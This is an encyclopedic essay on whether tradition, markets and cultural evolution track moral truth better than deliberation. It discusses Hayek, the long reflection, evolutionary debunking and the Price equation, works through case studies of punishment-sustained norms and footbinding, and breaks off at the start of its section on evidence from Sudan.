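# Whether uncoordinated social processes track moral truth better than deliberation

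## What it would mean for a social process to find moral truth

Whether uncoordinated social processes track moral truth better than deliberation is a question in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how groups come to know things. The uncoordinated processes are tradition, markets and open competition between ideas, whose results nobody plans. Deliberation takes place in assemblies, committees and perhaps whole societies that try to reason their way to an answer. The dispute follows the structure of an older one in economics about whether a central authority could run an economy as well as a market does.

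Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that a central board could not plan an economy well because nobody can collect the knowledge this requires, such as which machine stands idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. These facts change all the time, and a statistician reporting them to the board has to lump together items that differ in location and quality, which discards differences that a good decision may depend on. So the decision has to stay with the "man on the spot", and prices supply the rest of what that person needs to know. If a source of tin dries up or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises and users everywhere economise on tin, most of them without learning which happened.

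Critics of organised moral reflection say much the same about moral knowledge. Their main target is the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord promoted the idea. *Viatopia* (2026), an essay MacAskill wrote for the research organisation Forethought, now treats it as one of several possible routes to a good future. MacAskill spoke in 2018 of the reflection lasting perhaps a million years, and Ord wrote in 2020 of centuries or more. In a note to the forum version of the 2026 essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill says that with help from superintelligent AI, the reflection might not take long in calendar time.

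The economist Robin Hanson rejects the long reflection entirely in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021). The study of cultural evolution offers a milder case against central moral design. In *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, Vallinder draws on Joseph Henrich's view that people are bad at deliberately designing institutions and do better to maintain variety and let the alternatives compete. Vallinder adds that locking in today's values would be unwise, since almost every earlier era held some values that now look defective or horrifying.

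The reply is that the alternatives may not find moral truth either. Forethought sees little reason to expect market and geopolitical dynamics, left to run, to produce anything close to the best available future. Its *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds that evolutionary forces might settle the long-run future without anyone choosing it, so a society could miss an outcome that nearly all its members wanted. Some critics of the long reflection do not trust competition either. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a short online post, objects that the proposal seems to treat having too little time to think as the main thing wrong with people.

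Hayek's argument against planning does not automatically extend to morality. He grants that a well-chosen group of experts may have the best available scientific knowledge, and he rests his case on knowledge of particular circumstances. Some moral knowledge is of this second kind, such as a nurse's knowledge of which patient wants a blunt prognosis. But whether an animal's pain matters at all looks more like a question about a general rule, and nobody's particular circumstances give them much advantage in answering it, though a farmhand may know a good deal about whether the hens are in pain.

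A second gap is that Hayek takes people's ends as given. His problem is how to use resources well "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". A price can reflect how badly people want tin, but not whether they ought to want it. *Markets and Metis* (2024), which compares Hayek with the political scientist James C. Scott, reports that Scott shared Hayek's complaint about planners but thought capitalist markets also simplify perversely. That simplification could matter morally. If tin became scarce because a mine collapsed on its workers, the price would leave out the cause, which is the morally interesting part.

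### What tracking requires

An uncoordinated process is one whose overall result nobody chooses. For example, people walking to a bus stop may wear a footpath across a park lawn, though each of them only wanted to reach the stop. In deliberation, people exchange reasons about a question before they settle on an answer, as when two sisters discuss whether their father should move into a care home. Aggregation combines separately formed judgments by a rule, such as averaging fairground visitors' guesses at the weight of a cake. Real institutions mix the three. In an election, people argue before the votes are counted, and the parties' habits have usually developed over decades without a plan.

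A process *tracks* moral truth if it reaches its answers partly because they are right, so that it would have reached different answers had the truth been different. A working thermometer tracks the temperature in this way, whereas a dial painted to read 20 degrees is right only by coincidence when the room is at 20 degrees.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce that shows why it matters whether a process tracks truth. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your grounds for it, since the pill would have worked just as well if the belief were false. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat human values the same way. According to these arguments, our values lack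 justification because they were shaped by natural selection, which does not track moral truth. Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments extremely controversial, partly because some philosophers think they would undermine too many other beliefs.

The same reasoning applies to culture. If a norm became common because the groups that held it had more children, then its popularity is, on the face of it, no better a reason to accept it than the pill was. A defender of tradition can reply that tracking can be indirect. Tree rings track rainfall because growth depends on water, and norms might track what is good because societies with good norms tend to last. Most of the dispute between the two sides is about whether that link holds, and for which norms.

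Many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise. If so, it makes little sense to define tracking by what people would have believed if cruelty had been acceptable. The definition can instead hold the moral principle fixed and vary the facts it applies to. For example, if the wrongness of boiling an animal alive depends on whether it can feel, then a society that tracks the truth will change how it treats lobsters when it gets good evidence about what they feel, while a society whose rules follow taste and price will not.

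A process might produce moral ideas, spread them or evaluate them, and it also helps to keep these roles separate. Vallinder separates the first two. New variants arise at random, through copying mistakes and lucky inventions, or by guidance, when someone changes a practice because of experience or reasoning. Variants then spread as people copy the majority, often more than in proportion. For example, if three out of five websites recommend the same headphones, a conformist buys that pair more than 60 per cent of the time. People also copy those with prestige, and they take in some kinds of content, such as news about reputation and kinship, more readily than others.

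Ideas can arise and spread without anyone checking whether they are good. Vallinder's account of how innovations improve over time assumes that people can, at least to some extent, recognize an improvement. They can do this with arrows, because a better arrow brings home more game. It is much less clear what they should look at when judging a rule about who inherits the farm. A large port city may be excellent at producing and spreading new ways of living, while a philosophy seminar examines arguments carefully but spreads almost nothing. So evidence that open societies produce more moral ideas is not evidence that the better ones prevail.

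### What would make the answer correct

"Moral truth" can mean several things, and the question changes with each. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, defines moral realism as the view that there are objective moral facts. Debunking arguments are strongest against this view. In the philosopher Sharon Street's version, as Dale and Saad summarise it, there is no reason to think that grasping such facts would have helped people's ancestors reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had led people to them. If realism is true, a society might also find the moral truth and decline to act on it. Forethought expects the correct view, if there is one, to strike most people as weird or even alien.

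For a constructivist, a moral judgment is correct if suitable agents would accept it. Street defends a view of this kind, on which moral facts are whatever a certain procedure yields when applied to the moral attitudes people actually have. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette, where nobody worries that history has misled us about which fork to use, because our attitudes settle the matter. A different history would have produced different and equally correct table manners. On this view, a social process can track moral truth more easily, perhaps too easily, since the process being assessed has also shaped the attitudes that set the standard. A constructivist can avoid this circularity by restricting which agents count as suitable, for example to those who are informed and not under threat. A tradition then fails if such agents would reject it, however firmly its present members believe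 in it.

Relativism makes correctness depend on the standards of a particular society or person. In its simplest social form, a society's prevailing norms are right for that society by definition. No uncoordinated process could then go wrong, which settles the dispute. Almost the only question left is whether the norms reflect what people think, because everyone in a village may follow a custom that each privately dislikes. Realists and constructivists both allow that a whole society may be mistaken, so they have more to investigate and can largely share their evidence.

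### Judging a process without an answer key

We can check a weather forecast against the next day's weather, but we have no similar way to check a moral judgment. Grading the reasoning instead of the result does not help much. When MacAskill proposed arranging collective deliberation so that better arguments win out over time, the writer Wei Dai commented that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better.

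One substitute is to test a process on factual questions whose answers are known. Tradition can do very well on these. Vallinder retells Henrich's story of explorers who ran out of food while crossing Australia in 1860. They had eaten bread that Aboriginal people made from the nardoo plant, so they gathered the plant, ground it and baked their own. They grew weaker and some of them died, because nardoo is indigestible and mildly toxic unless the cook follows an elaborate procedure, which many generations had worked out by trial and error. This success may not carry over to morality, because people who eat badly prepared nardoo get sick themselves, while a bad moral rule often harms someone other than the people who follow it. According to Forethought, people kill some 200 million chickens a day, and even if that is a terrible wrong, it doesn't make the farmers ill.

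Convergence is another possible sign that a process has found moral truth. If groups that began far apart arrive at the same judgment, one explanation is that the judgment is correct. Forethought lists others. Health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so agreement about them reveals little about what people value for its own sake. Pressure also produces agreement. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the Mormon church's president reported a revelation and the church gave up polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. And people have done so little moral reflection that their views may not have had time to diverge. "Arational convergence", the phrase in Hassan's title, is a good name for agreement that comes from something other than reasons. To use convergence as evidence, one has to rule out this kind of agreement, which is hard to do for societies that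 have traded with and conquered each other for centuries.

A failure to converge is also hard to interpret. Hassan describes a common argument that if moral disagreements would persist among rational, open-minded people who knew all the relevant non-moral facts, then moral realism is false. A process that leaves people divided may have failed to find the answer, or there may be no single answer.

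Another test is whether a judgment would survive better information and the removal of self-interest. A mill owner's defence of child labour looks worse once we imagine the owner without a mill and fully informed about the children's health. This is probably the most natural of the four tests, but most of it has to be imagined, and someone has to decide how much weight first intuitions get against a simpler theory and how far reflection should take people from their starting point. Forethought calls such choices "free parameters" and argues that, if there are no objective moral facts, equally well-informed people who make them differently need not reach the same conclusions. Even two people who both arrived at classical utilitarianism would still have to agree on which experiences are best. Removing self-interest also doesn't correct a bias that everyone shares. A panel with no money in farming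 may still favour humans over animals, because all its members are human.

That leaves the past cases that nearly everyone now considers settled, especially slavery. A method that would have led people to accept slavery in 1750 is badly flawed, and abolition at least provides a record of which processes helped. But Forethought points out that modern people were shaped by the history they are judging, so it is unsurprising that they approve of where it led. If Germany had won the Second World War, or the Soviet Union the Cold War, the values that people now see as progress might have been much more authoritarian. This weakens the inference that a process is reliable because it changed our values in this direction, but it gives no reason to doubt that slavery was wrong.

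The settled cases are also a skewed sample. Much of the progress against discrimination came about because its victims argued, protested and went on strike. A process could get all of those cases right and still fail whenever the victims cannot speak for themselves, as with chickens or people not yet born.

The substitute tests fail under different conditions, so a process that does well on several deserves more trust than one that does well on only one. But they all depend on someone's present moral judgment, if only to decide which cases are settled or which biases to remove.

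### Four questions to put to any process

Even without an answer key, it is possible to look at how a process works and ask whether it is the sort of thing that could find moral truth. Four questions do most of the work:

1. What does the process reward?
2. Does that go with being right?
3. What corrects its errors?
4. How would failure show?

The tin market does well on all four, but only for questions about tin. It rewards people who move the metal to where buyers will pay most for it, and those people tend to be right about where it is scarce. A trader who misjudges this loses money. If the market stopped working, there would be shortages in one place and unsold stock in another, and people would notice.

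The answers change if the subject is human welfare. As Ord pointed out in the discussion under MacAskill's essay, economists have proved only that a market without failures reaches a point where nobody can gain without someone else losing. They have not proved that such a market maximises social welfare, though many people believe they have. A world with billions of people in poverty can meet the condition they did prove, and no trader loses money because of that poverty.

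Another example is a custom by which the eldest son inherits the whole farm. It keeps farms in one piece, and families with large farms may outlast families that divide theirs, so the custom could spread whether or not it is fair to the daughters. The daughters might correct it by objecting or leaving if they have somewhere to go. If they have nowhere to go, a visitor would find a stable custom and few complaints, as would also be the case if the custom were fair.

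## What evolved rules are selected for

In 1945 Hayek took people's ends as given and asked how best to serve them. His later books extend the argument to the ends themselves. According to *The Creative Powers of a Free Civilization*, a chapter of his *Constitution of Liberty* (1960), values evolve much as tools do, and people only partly understand why their moral rules help their society last. If so, a custom such as leaving the whole farm to the eldest son could contain knowledge that nobody in the family can put into words.

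The argument starts from Hayek's point in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* that the success of anyone's plans depends on far more facts than that person can know. People manage anyway because they follow rules, many of which they could not state. For instance, a merchant who ships cloth on credit to a stranger relies on people's general habit of paying debts.

Hayek argues in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) that groups took up practices by accident or for unrelated reasons, and kept some of them because they helped the group prevail over others. The rules he mainly has in mind, most of them prohibitions, include private property, honesty, contract and trade. These rules let strangers deal with each other, so the groups that kept them grew richer and more populous and took in outsiders. He thinks people have always disliked the rules because they go against instincts that evolved in small bands where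 everyone knew each other. But he also thinks a society that treated every stranger as a neighbour would have stayed small.

After generations of trial and error, the surviving rules may therefore embody more experience than any one person has. People cannot judge these rules from outside, because their reason developed within the same traditions. So Hayek wants reformers to examine one rule at a time while taking the others for granted, and he puts the burden of proof on the reformers. People who designed a moral code from scratch would unknowingly discard the information contained in the existing rules.

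Hayek does not claim that whatever survives is good. He remarks that cockroaches have also lasted a long time, and that evolved rules do not always help even the group that follows them. In the 1960 chapter he calls it a mistake to infer what our values ought to be from the fact that they evolved. Yet two sentences later he writes that the final decision about good and bad will come from "the decline of the groups that have adhered to the 'wrong' beliefs". The quotation marks around "wrong" leave it unclear whether he means that those groups were morally mistaken or only that they declined.

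Another of his arguments avoids this difficulty. He argues that the world can feed its present population only because people follow the rules of the market, so discarding those rules would "doom a large part of mankind to poverty and death". If so, anyone who thinks mass death is bad has a strong reason to keep them. But this reason combines an ordinary moral judgment with a claim about economics, and it would be just as strong if the rules had been deliberately designed rather than evolved.

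### Growth, conquest and imitation

In *Hayek's Theory of Cultural Group Selection* (1987), Steele identifies three ways in Hayek's work that one group's rules can replace another's: the successful group outbreeds the other, conquers it or attracts imitators. These mechanisms can favour different rules. Civilisation depends on cities, but for much of history city populations grew more slowly than rural ones, and many cities would have shrunk without migrants from the countryside. Conquerors often adopt the culture of the people they conquer, as in Normandy, where the grandchildren of the Scandinavian conquerors spoke only Norman French. Imitation spreads practices more reliably, but people who imitate a successful group usually have a theory about what made it successful. Their imitation therefore depends on the conscious judgment that Hayek's account was supposed to do without.

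Steele also doubts that there were enough separate groups for selection to act on. English institutions developed inside one continuous society, where statesmen improvised and factions fought. There were never thousands of separate Englands, with the worst dying out. Group selection also poses a problem for Hayek's advice to reform one rule at a time. If only whole systems of rules have been through selection, changing one rule gives a group a system that hasn't been through it.

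The economist Viktor Vanberg raised a different problem, discussed in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems* (Whitman 1998). A group of honest people may do better than a group of cheats, but a cheat among honest people may do best, so it is unclear how honesty could last long enough to help the group. *The Emergence of Hayek's Ideas on Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell 2000) lists similar doubts among biologists as one of the main criticisms of Hayek's theory. Vanberg adds that a group can get stuck with a poor convention because nobody gains by switching alone.

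Whitman replies that some groups do solve the cheating problem, for example when their members refuse to deal again with anyone who has cheated them. Those groups then have an advantage over the rest. This seems right, though Whitman grants that Hayek says little about how a group first finds such a solution. Punishment can also keep a rule in place, even a harmful one.

*The Fatal Conceit* also prompted a short essay, *The Evolution of the Market*, which suggests measuring evolutionary success by how well rules spread rather than by how many people they support. A rule lasts if each person prefers to follow it when others do, and it spreads more easily if people benefit from following it even when few others do. Suppose traders arrive at a self-sufficient fishing village. The first villagers to trade with them do well and their neighbours copy them, until overfishing leaves no fish. The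 market has spread, but the village can now feed fewer people. Deadly viruses likewise spread well through human populations. The essay accepts that markets probably promote population growth, but denies that we can infer this from the fact that they evolved.

This shows that "success" covers several things, most of which have no obvious connection with morality. Steele observes, for example, that conquest proves only that a culture had some ability to conquer. Group selection may still happen.

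### Adapted, but to what?

Whitman shows that many critics are unfair to accuse Hayek of believing that whatever exists is for the best. Hayek did not claim that traditions are good because they have survived, any more than cockroaches are. He also recognised that judge-made law can develop in ways that only legislation can correct.

Whitman also argues that an evolutionary theory need not be Panglossian, because even biological evolution does not produce perfect results. That would require unlimited time and an unchanging environment. One species of gannet, for example, lays a single egg although it could raise two chicks. Useless traits can persist, and harmful ones can spread along with useful ones. Similarly, a false belief about nature may survive because it belongs to a religion whose practices benefit its followers.

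This clears Hayek of Panglossianism, but it leaves the harder problem of whether the fittest norms are good. Every failure on Whitman's list is a failure of fitness. The gannet that lays one egg, for example, leaves fewer descendants than it could. If cultures had unlimited time and a stable environment, they would end up with the norms that spread best, and those might still be bad. Whitman acknowledges in passing that anyone who uses evolutionary theory to tell good traditions from bad ones has to approve of the standard by which traditions are selected, as Hayek apparently did.

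Some of Hayek's allies did not go this far. *Hayek and the Forces of History* was written by an economist who met Hayek in 1982 to discuss drafts of *The Fatal Conceit*. The essay is sympathetic to much of Hayek's vision but does not accept a last step that seems to need "a faith in the beneficent working of the evolutionary process".

### The arithmetic of the reversal

An equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970 makes the problem exact. Suppose that each norm has some degree of goodness, *g*, by whatever standard is correct. It also has a cultural fitness, *w*, which is the number of people who will hold it in the next round for each person who holds it now. If people pass norms on unchanged, then in each round the average goodness of the norms in circulation changes by

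Δḡ = Cov(w, g) / w̄

A bar over a letter means the average across everyone who holds a norm now. Cov(*w*, *g*) is the covariance of fitness and goodness, which is positive if fitter norms tend to be better and negative if they tend to be worse.

Each round multiplies each norm's share of the population by *w*/w̄. The new average goodness is therefore the average of *w* × *g*, divided by w̄. Subtracting the old average, ḡ, leaves the average of *w* × *g* minus w̄ × ḡ, all divided by w̄. The numerator is, by definition, the covariance of *w* and *g*.

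Suppose half the villages in a dry valley share their water with the villages downstream, and the other half keep it all. Sharing has goodness 1 and fitness 1.0. Keeping the water has goodness 0, but villages that do it grow more grain and found more new villages, so its fitness is 1.2. Average fitness is 1.1 and average goodness is 0.5. The average of fitness times goodness is also 0.5, so the covariance between them is 0.5 − (1.1 × 0.5) = −0.05. Dividing this by the average fitness of 1.1 gives a change in average goodness of about −0.045.

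The good norm has fallen from 50 per cent to about 45 per cent in one round. After ten rounds, villages that keep their water outnumber those that share by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, to one, so the good norm's share is about 14 per cent. This happens because the villages that keep their water multiply while the number of sharing villages stays the same, not because anyone has come to think that keeping the water is right. If the two fitness values were swapped, the good norm would rise to about 86 per cent, again without anyone learning anything about right and wrong.

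A defender of tradition therefore has to show that the covariance is positive. Showing that a tradition is old or has passed many trials isn't enough, because if the covariance is negative, more rounds of selection make the rules worse.

Even a positive covariance between a norm's moral goodness and its fitness doesn't mean that selection tracks moral truth. Suppose a religion teaches kindness to servants and also forbids drinking downstream of the latrines. It spreads because its followers stay healthy, and kindness to servants spreads with it. Kindness now covaries with fitness, but cruelty would have spread just as well if the religion had taught that instead. For selection to track moral truth, a norm has to spread at least partly because of what makes it good.

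Price's full equation has a second term, for changes people make to a norm as they pass it on. Suppose that in each round, one in twelve of the villages that would have inherited the bad norm adopts the good one instead. This cancels the effect of selection and keeps the good norm in half of the villages. The villagers might switch because they heard an argument or saw what happened downstream. So a society can improve morally even while selection favors worse norms, if people revise their norms often enough and mostly in the right direction.

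### What would do the work of profit and loss

In a market, profit and loss do much to keep prices in line with what buyers want. A tin trader who misjudges what buyers will pay loses money roughly in proportion to the error. What would similarly correct a society that is wrong about how to treat orphans?

In 1960 Hayek proposed the decline of groups as the sign that their moral rules are mistaken, but this is a poor substitute for a trader's losses. Steele argues that selection among whole groups would be slower than the genetic selection of individuals. The sign is also unreliable, because groups decline through drought, plague and invasion by neighbours with better cavalry. The harm from a moral mistake often falls on somebody else, so a people that raids its neighbours for slaves may flourish for centuries while the neighbours suffer. Group survival also does not measure how orphans fare,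 whereas a trader's losses do measure a misjudgment of demand.

Hayek gives a more promising answer elsewhere in *The Constitution of Liberty*. He values moral rules that people follow voluntarily and can break if they are willing to accept their neighbours' disapproval. Different people can then live by somewhat different rules, and the more effective rules can spread. Suppose masters in a town customarily beat their apprentices. If apprentices can choose their masters, masters who beat apprentices will have trouble finding any, and the custom may die out. The harm the custom does would then have lowered its fitness, much as bad judgment shrinks a trader's capital.

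This works only if those harmed by a rule can affect whether it spreads. An apprentice whose parents have signed a seven-year contract can do little, and a carthorse can do nothing. So the covariance probably differs across kinds of norm. It is likely to be positive for honest dealing among merchants who can take their business elsewhere, but there is much less reason to expect this where the victims cannot leave and have no say.

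Whitman's account of selection helps to explain the difference. Groups may grow or shrink because of their norms, but people also adopt ideas that they find attractive, useful or plausible. European women began having fewer children after industrialisation, although a preference for small families is a reproductive handicap, so human judgment can evidently override reproductive advantage. That helps morality if people like a norm because it is good, but does harm if they like it because someone else bears the burden.

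### Evolutionary debunking

Evolutionary debunking arguments raise the same doubt about moral beliefs in general. Sharon Street set out one of the best known in 2006. Most people believe they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Parents who felt this way left more descendants, and they would have done so whether or not the belief was true.

Street then gives moral realists two uncomfortable options. They can accept that selection gave people true moral beliefs by coincidence, or they can say that grasping the moral facts helped our ancestors survive. Street considers the second option bad science, because the belief's effect on how parents behave already explains why it spread.

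Street gives up realism for constructivism. Richard Joyce, who devised the belief pill example, draws a more sceptical conclusion. He thinks that we claim to describe objective facts when we make moral judgments, but that the evolutionary origin of these judgments leaves us without justification for believing them.

Both arguments mainly concern inherited psychology. Derek Parfit thought that cultural evolution might be less damaging to the credibility of moral beliefs, since helping a community to "survive and flourish" does not obviously make a belief suspect. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, replies that the means of inheritance makes no difference. If we hold a belief because societies that held it outlasted the others, it is as suspect as an instinct. Cofnas is right about survival. But Parfit also said "flourish", and if this means that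 people's lives went well, a process that favoured flourishing communities would respond to something that matters morally. Hayek's theory mostly relies on population and wealth, which are weaker evidence of flourishing.

Cofnas then describes how genes and culture, evolving together, could have tracked mind-independent moral truth. The explanation builds on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of early human bands. Boehm thinks that dominant males ruled these bands until about 250,000 years ago, much as they rule groups of chimpanzees. Then the other men joined forces, overthrew them and agreed that no man could give orders to another and that hunters had to share the meat of large animals. Bands enforced these rules by teasing, shaming, expulsion and occasionally execution. Over many generations, this favoured people who internalised their group's rules, and a conscience evolved.

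The main evidence comes from twentieth-century nomadic foragers, who according to Boehm all enforced political equality among men. Butchered bones from the Middle East are also consistent with this account. Cut marks from 400,000 years ago run in many directions, as if several people had cut up the carcass, while those from 200,000 years ago look more like one person divided the meat.

On this account, people shaped the human conscience by trying to improve society, though they did not intend to change human nature. If they had discovered some moral truths by reasoning and punished those who ignored them, human instincts would have come to fit those truths because they were true. Cofnas calls this "realist social selection". It poses a problem for critics of deliberation, because the moral knowledge would have come from people consciously agreeing on rules, and selection would only have passed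 it on.

Cofnas thinks moral insight probably did not produce the rules against domination and for sharing. Men who get rid of a bully don't need to know anything about justice. Primates evolved to dislike domination because low rank tends to mean fewer offspring. A man who is unlikely to become the dominant male does better if there isn't one, and a hunter who sometimes comes home with nothing gains from a rule that others must share. These evolved desires would have produced the same rules without any moral insight, so a moral realist who credits moral insight has to accept a large coincidence.

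The philosopher William FitzPatrick has complained that debunkers assume an evolutionary story that suits them. Cofnas answers that in this case both sides accept the same story and disagree only about motives. The foragers' rules varied widely in how they treated women and often gave outsiders little or no moral standing. Cofnas does not count this against the realist, since early moral knowledge could have been incomplete. But the gaps are where we would expect them if the rules arose from self-interest, which is some evidence that they did.

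If evolved desires guided those first rule-makers, they may guide a modern assembly as well. This is a real problem for deliberation, but it does not help tradition, because people with the same desires made and kept the traditional rules. The case against uncoordinated processes needs only the claim that fitness and goodness do not always coincide. If it depended on debunking every moral belief, it would defeat itself, because nobody could then say that a norm which had spread was bad.

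### If cooperation is part of morality

A constructivist can reply that moral rules are the rules people could agree to live by. Keeping promises and settling quarrels without bloodshed would then be part of morality, and a process that favours such rules would need no further luck to arrive at moral truth. Cofnas cites 2019 work by Oliver Curry and colleagues arguing that people everywhere treat behaviour relevant to cooperation as a moral matter.

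The reply gives good reason to expect a positive covariance when a rule spreads because it lets people cooperate on terms they all accept. But people can also cooperate in doing harm. The crew of a slave ship may be loyal, disciplined and fair in dividing the profits. Selection may favour such crews even though the people in the hold would reject the arrangement.

Hayek's own theory also fits badly with the reply. He thinks that people resent the rules of the market and do not understand their benefits, and he doubts that people chose them. "These constraints selected us", he writes. On his account, then, the rules survived for some reason other than people finding them acceptable. A constructivist might answer that people would accept the rules if they understood the benefits. This may well be true for property and contract, but finding out would require deliberation, since someone would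 have to explain the benefits to the people concerned and listen to their objections.

### What the reversal proves

Tradition and competition preserve rules that spread, so they collect dispersed moral knowledge only if the rules that spread also tend to be good. This challenges the reasoning of critics of organised moral reflection, who prefer tradition and competition because they think no deliberating body could collect that knowledge.

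The dispersed-knowledge objection does not depend on why customs spread. If thousands of families have each learned something about caring for a dying parent that they could not easily write down, a national commission on end-of-life care would miss most of it. That would be true even if deathbed customs had spread only because the priests who promoted them charged a fee. Refuting the objection would require showing that moral knowledge is less scattered than the critics believe, or that a deliberating body can gather enough of it.

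The reversal supports the more limited conclusion that the objection may be true without favouring any alternative to deliberation. A commission's failure to capture what families know is a reason to prefer custom only if custom preserves more of that knowledge or does better in some other way.

Part of Hayek's presumption in favour of established rules is still sound. Other arrangements may depend on an old rule in ways that nobody has noticed, so it is sensible to change it carefully and watch what happens. But this applies to bad rules as much as to good ones, so it does not justify the rules themselves. For example, a country that abolishes debt bondage may need to find poor farmers another source of credit before the next planting season.

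## When surviving traditions are harmful

Some harmful traditions are a bigger problem than others for anyone who trusts what has lasted. Some customs leave nearly everyone who follows them worse off, and Hayek could treat these as customs that selection has not yet removed. Others make a group richer or stronger at the expense of its neighbours or some of its own members. Slave raiding is a stronger counterexample for this reason, since it may have spread because it benefited the groups that practised it.

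### How a bad rule can last

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson pioneered mathematical models of cultural evolution. Their 1992 paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that punishment can sustain a custom whether or not it does any good. Suppose a village requires every household to burn five sacks of grain each autumn. The neighbours take 20 sacks from any household that refuses, and 20 from any that won't help enforce the rule. Enforcement takes each household one sack's worth of effort. A household that thinks the rule is idiotic will still burn its grain, because five sacks is less than 20, and it will still punish others, because one sack is less than 20.

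*Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd 2001) models a group of *N* people, each of whom can contribute at a cost *C* to produce a benefit *B* that the whole group shares. Each punisher takes an amount ρ from anyone who doesn't contribute. If everybody punishes and nobody makes mistakes, contributing is the better choice whenever *N*ρ is greater than *C*. *B* doesn't affect this condition because people who don't contribute still get their share of it. The condition is therefore the same when *B* is negative and contributing harms the group.

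The 1992 model requires people to punish those who fail to punish, then those who let them off, and so on forever. Henrich and Boyd think this "seems like a mathematical trick" and replace it with a slight tendency to copy the majority. When nearly everyone obeys a rule, there is hardly anyone to punish, so people who are willing to punish do only slightly worse than people who leave it to others, and a little conformity can make up the difference. If people break the rule by mistake one time in a hundred, and punishing someone harms the punisher a third as much as the person punished, copying the majority needs only about 0.3 per cent of the weight in people's choices, with the rest going to copying whoever does best. Without punishment, conformity would need more than half the weight to sustain a rule that leaves those who follow it worse off.

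Chudek, Zhao and Henrich acknowledge in *Culture-Gene Coevolution, Large-Scale Cooperation and the Shaping of Human Social Psychology* that the mechanisms sustaining cooperation can also sustain food taboos that help nobody and practices that damage the whole group.

Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* with students in Melbourne, who played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 30 units of money and could put up to 20 of them into a common pot. Each unit in the pot returned 0.2 units to each of the four players, or 0.8 in total, so contributing lost money for both the contributor and the group. In half of the groups, players could also spend one unit to take three units from another player.

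Players contributed an average of 0.7 units per round without punishment and 3.4 units with it. In another version, the group got back exactly what it put in, so contributing was merely pointless. The averages there were 1.6 units without punishment and 5.6 with it. Most punishment fell on players who gave less than the others.

The researchers then asked 115 other people to rate how socially appropriate each contribution would be, and paid them a bonus if they picked the most common answer. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate. Some raters had first seen the record of a real group, and those who saw more punishment rated giving nothing as more inappropriate. People may infer from a punishment that its target did something wrong. But groups that punished more may also have contributed more, which could have influenced the raters too.

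The harm in this experiment was small. The extra contributions cost each player about 11 of the 600 units they received over the whole game, not counting losses from punishment. The students also didn't invent the norm. They seem to have brought the habit of sharing, which is usually good, into a game where it did damage. Abbink and colleagues compare it to exchanging Christmas presents, which is generous and inefficient. So the experiment supports the claim that punishment can prop up a familiar rule where it does harm, but not the broader claim that it can prop up "anything else". It is also unclear whether people behave like this outside the laboratory. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in experiments but finds little ethnographic or historical evidence that it is important elsewhere.

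Outside the laboratory, however, people can often penalise someone at almost no cost to themselves, for instance by marrying somebody else.

### Footbinding as a trap

When a Chinese girl was about six to eight years old, the women of her family bent her four smaller toes under her foot, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot tightly bandaged day and night. They wanted a foot about four inches long. Perhaps one girl in ten died. Footbinding lasted for roughly a thousand years, and in 1835 it affected between 50 and 80 per cent of women, depending on the place.

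Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, explains footbinding as a convention, which people follow because others do. Parents wanted their daughters to marry, and families seeking a wife for their son took bound feet as a sign that she would be faithful. If everyone had stopped at once, girls would have married just as well and been able to walk. But a family that stopped alone risked leaving its daughter unmarried. Mackie compares this to a theatre where the front row stands up, so everyone behind has to stand too, and anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage.

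On this account, footbinding at first benefited an emperor who had thousands of women and wanted to be sure that their children were his, since women who could barely walk were easier to guard. Families who hoped to place a daughter at court copied the practice, and then the families below them did the same. It eventually reached ordinary couples and left them worse off, because the husband had only one wife to worry about and her injuries made her less able to work and bear children.

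False beliefs helped keep the custom going. Many people thought that binding promoted health and fertility, and a family could test this only by risking a daughter's marriage. Mackie calls such a belief a trap, because testing it is too risky.

China's Manchu rulers banned footbinding in 1665, with severe penalties, and again in 1847, but neither ban worked. In 1874, missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise mattered as much as the first, because it meant there would be husbands for the unbound girls. Larger societies followed in the 1890s, one of which eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the rate of footbinding fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919.

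The timing fits Mackie's theory, but it also fits another. The anthropologist Hill Gates surveyed Chinese women and found that almost none remembered any campaign against footbinding. The custom had been more common where girls did work they could do with bound feet, such as making textiles at home, and Gates thinks it declined when factory goods replaced what they made. Mackie regards this as an addition to the convention theory, since families did weigh a daughter's marriage prospects against their need for her labour. But if Gates is right, footbinding may have been less a pure loss to families than a way for parents to gain at their daughters' expense.

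### Evidence from Sudan

Mackie applied the same theory to infibulation, the most severe form of female genital cutting, which leaves only a small opening after the wound heals. A 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students looked like good evidence for it. About 60 per cent favoured abolishing genital cutting, yet 66 per cent of the women and half of the men planned it for their own daughters. Mackie proposed pledges like the Chinese ones, and later learned that villagers in Senegal, starting in Malicounda, had independently come up with the same idea. Development agencies now spend millions of dollars a year on programmes in which families publicly declare that they will stop.

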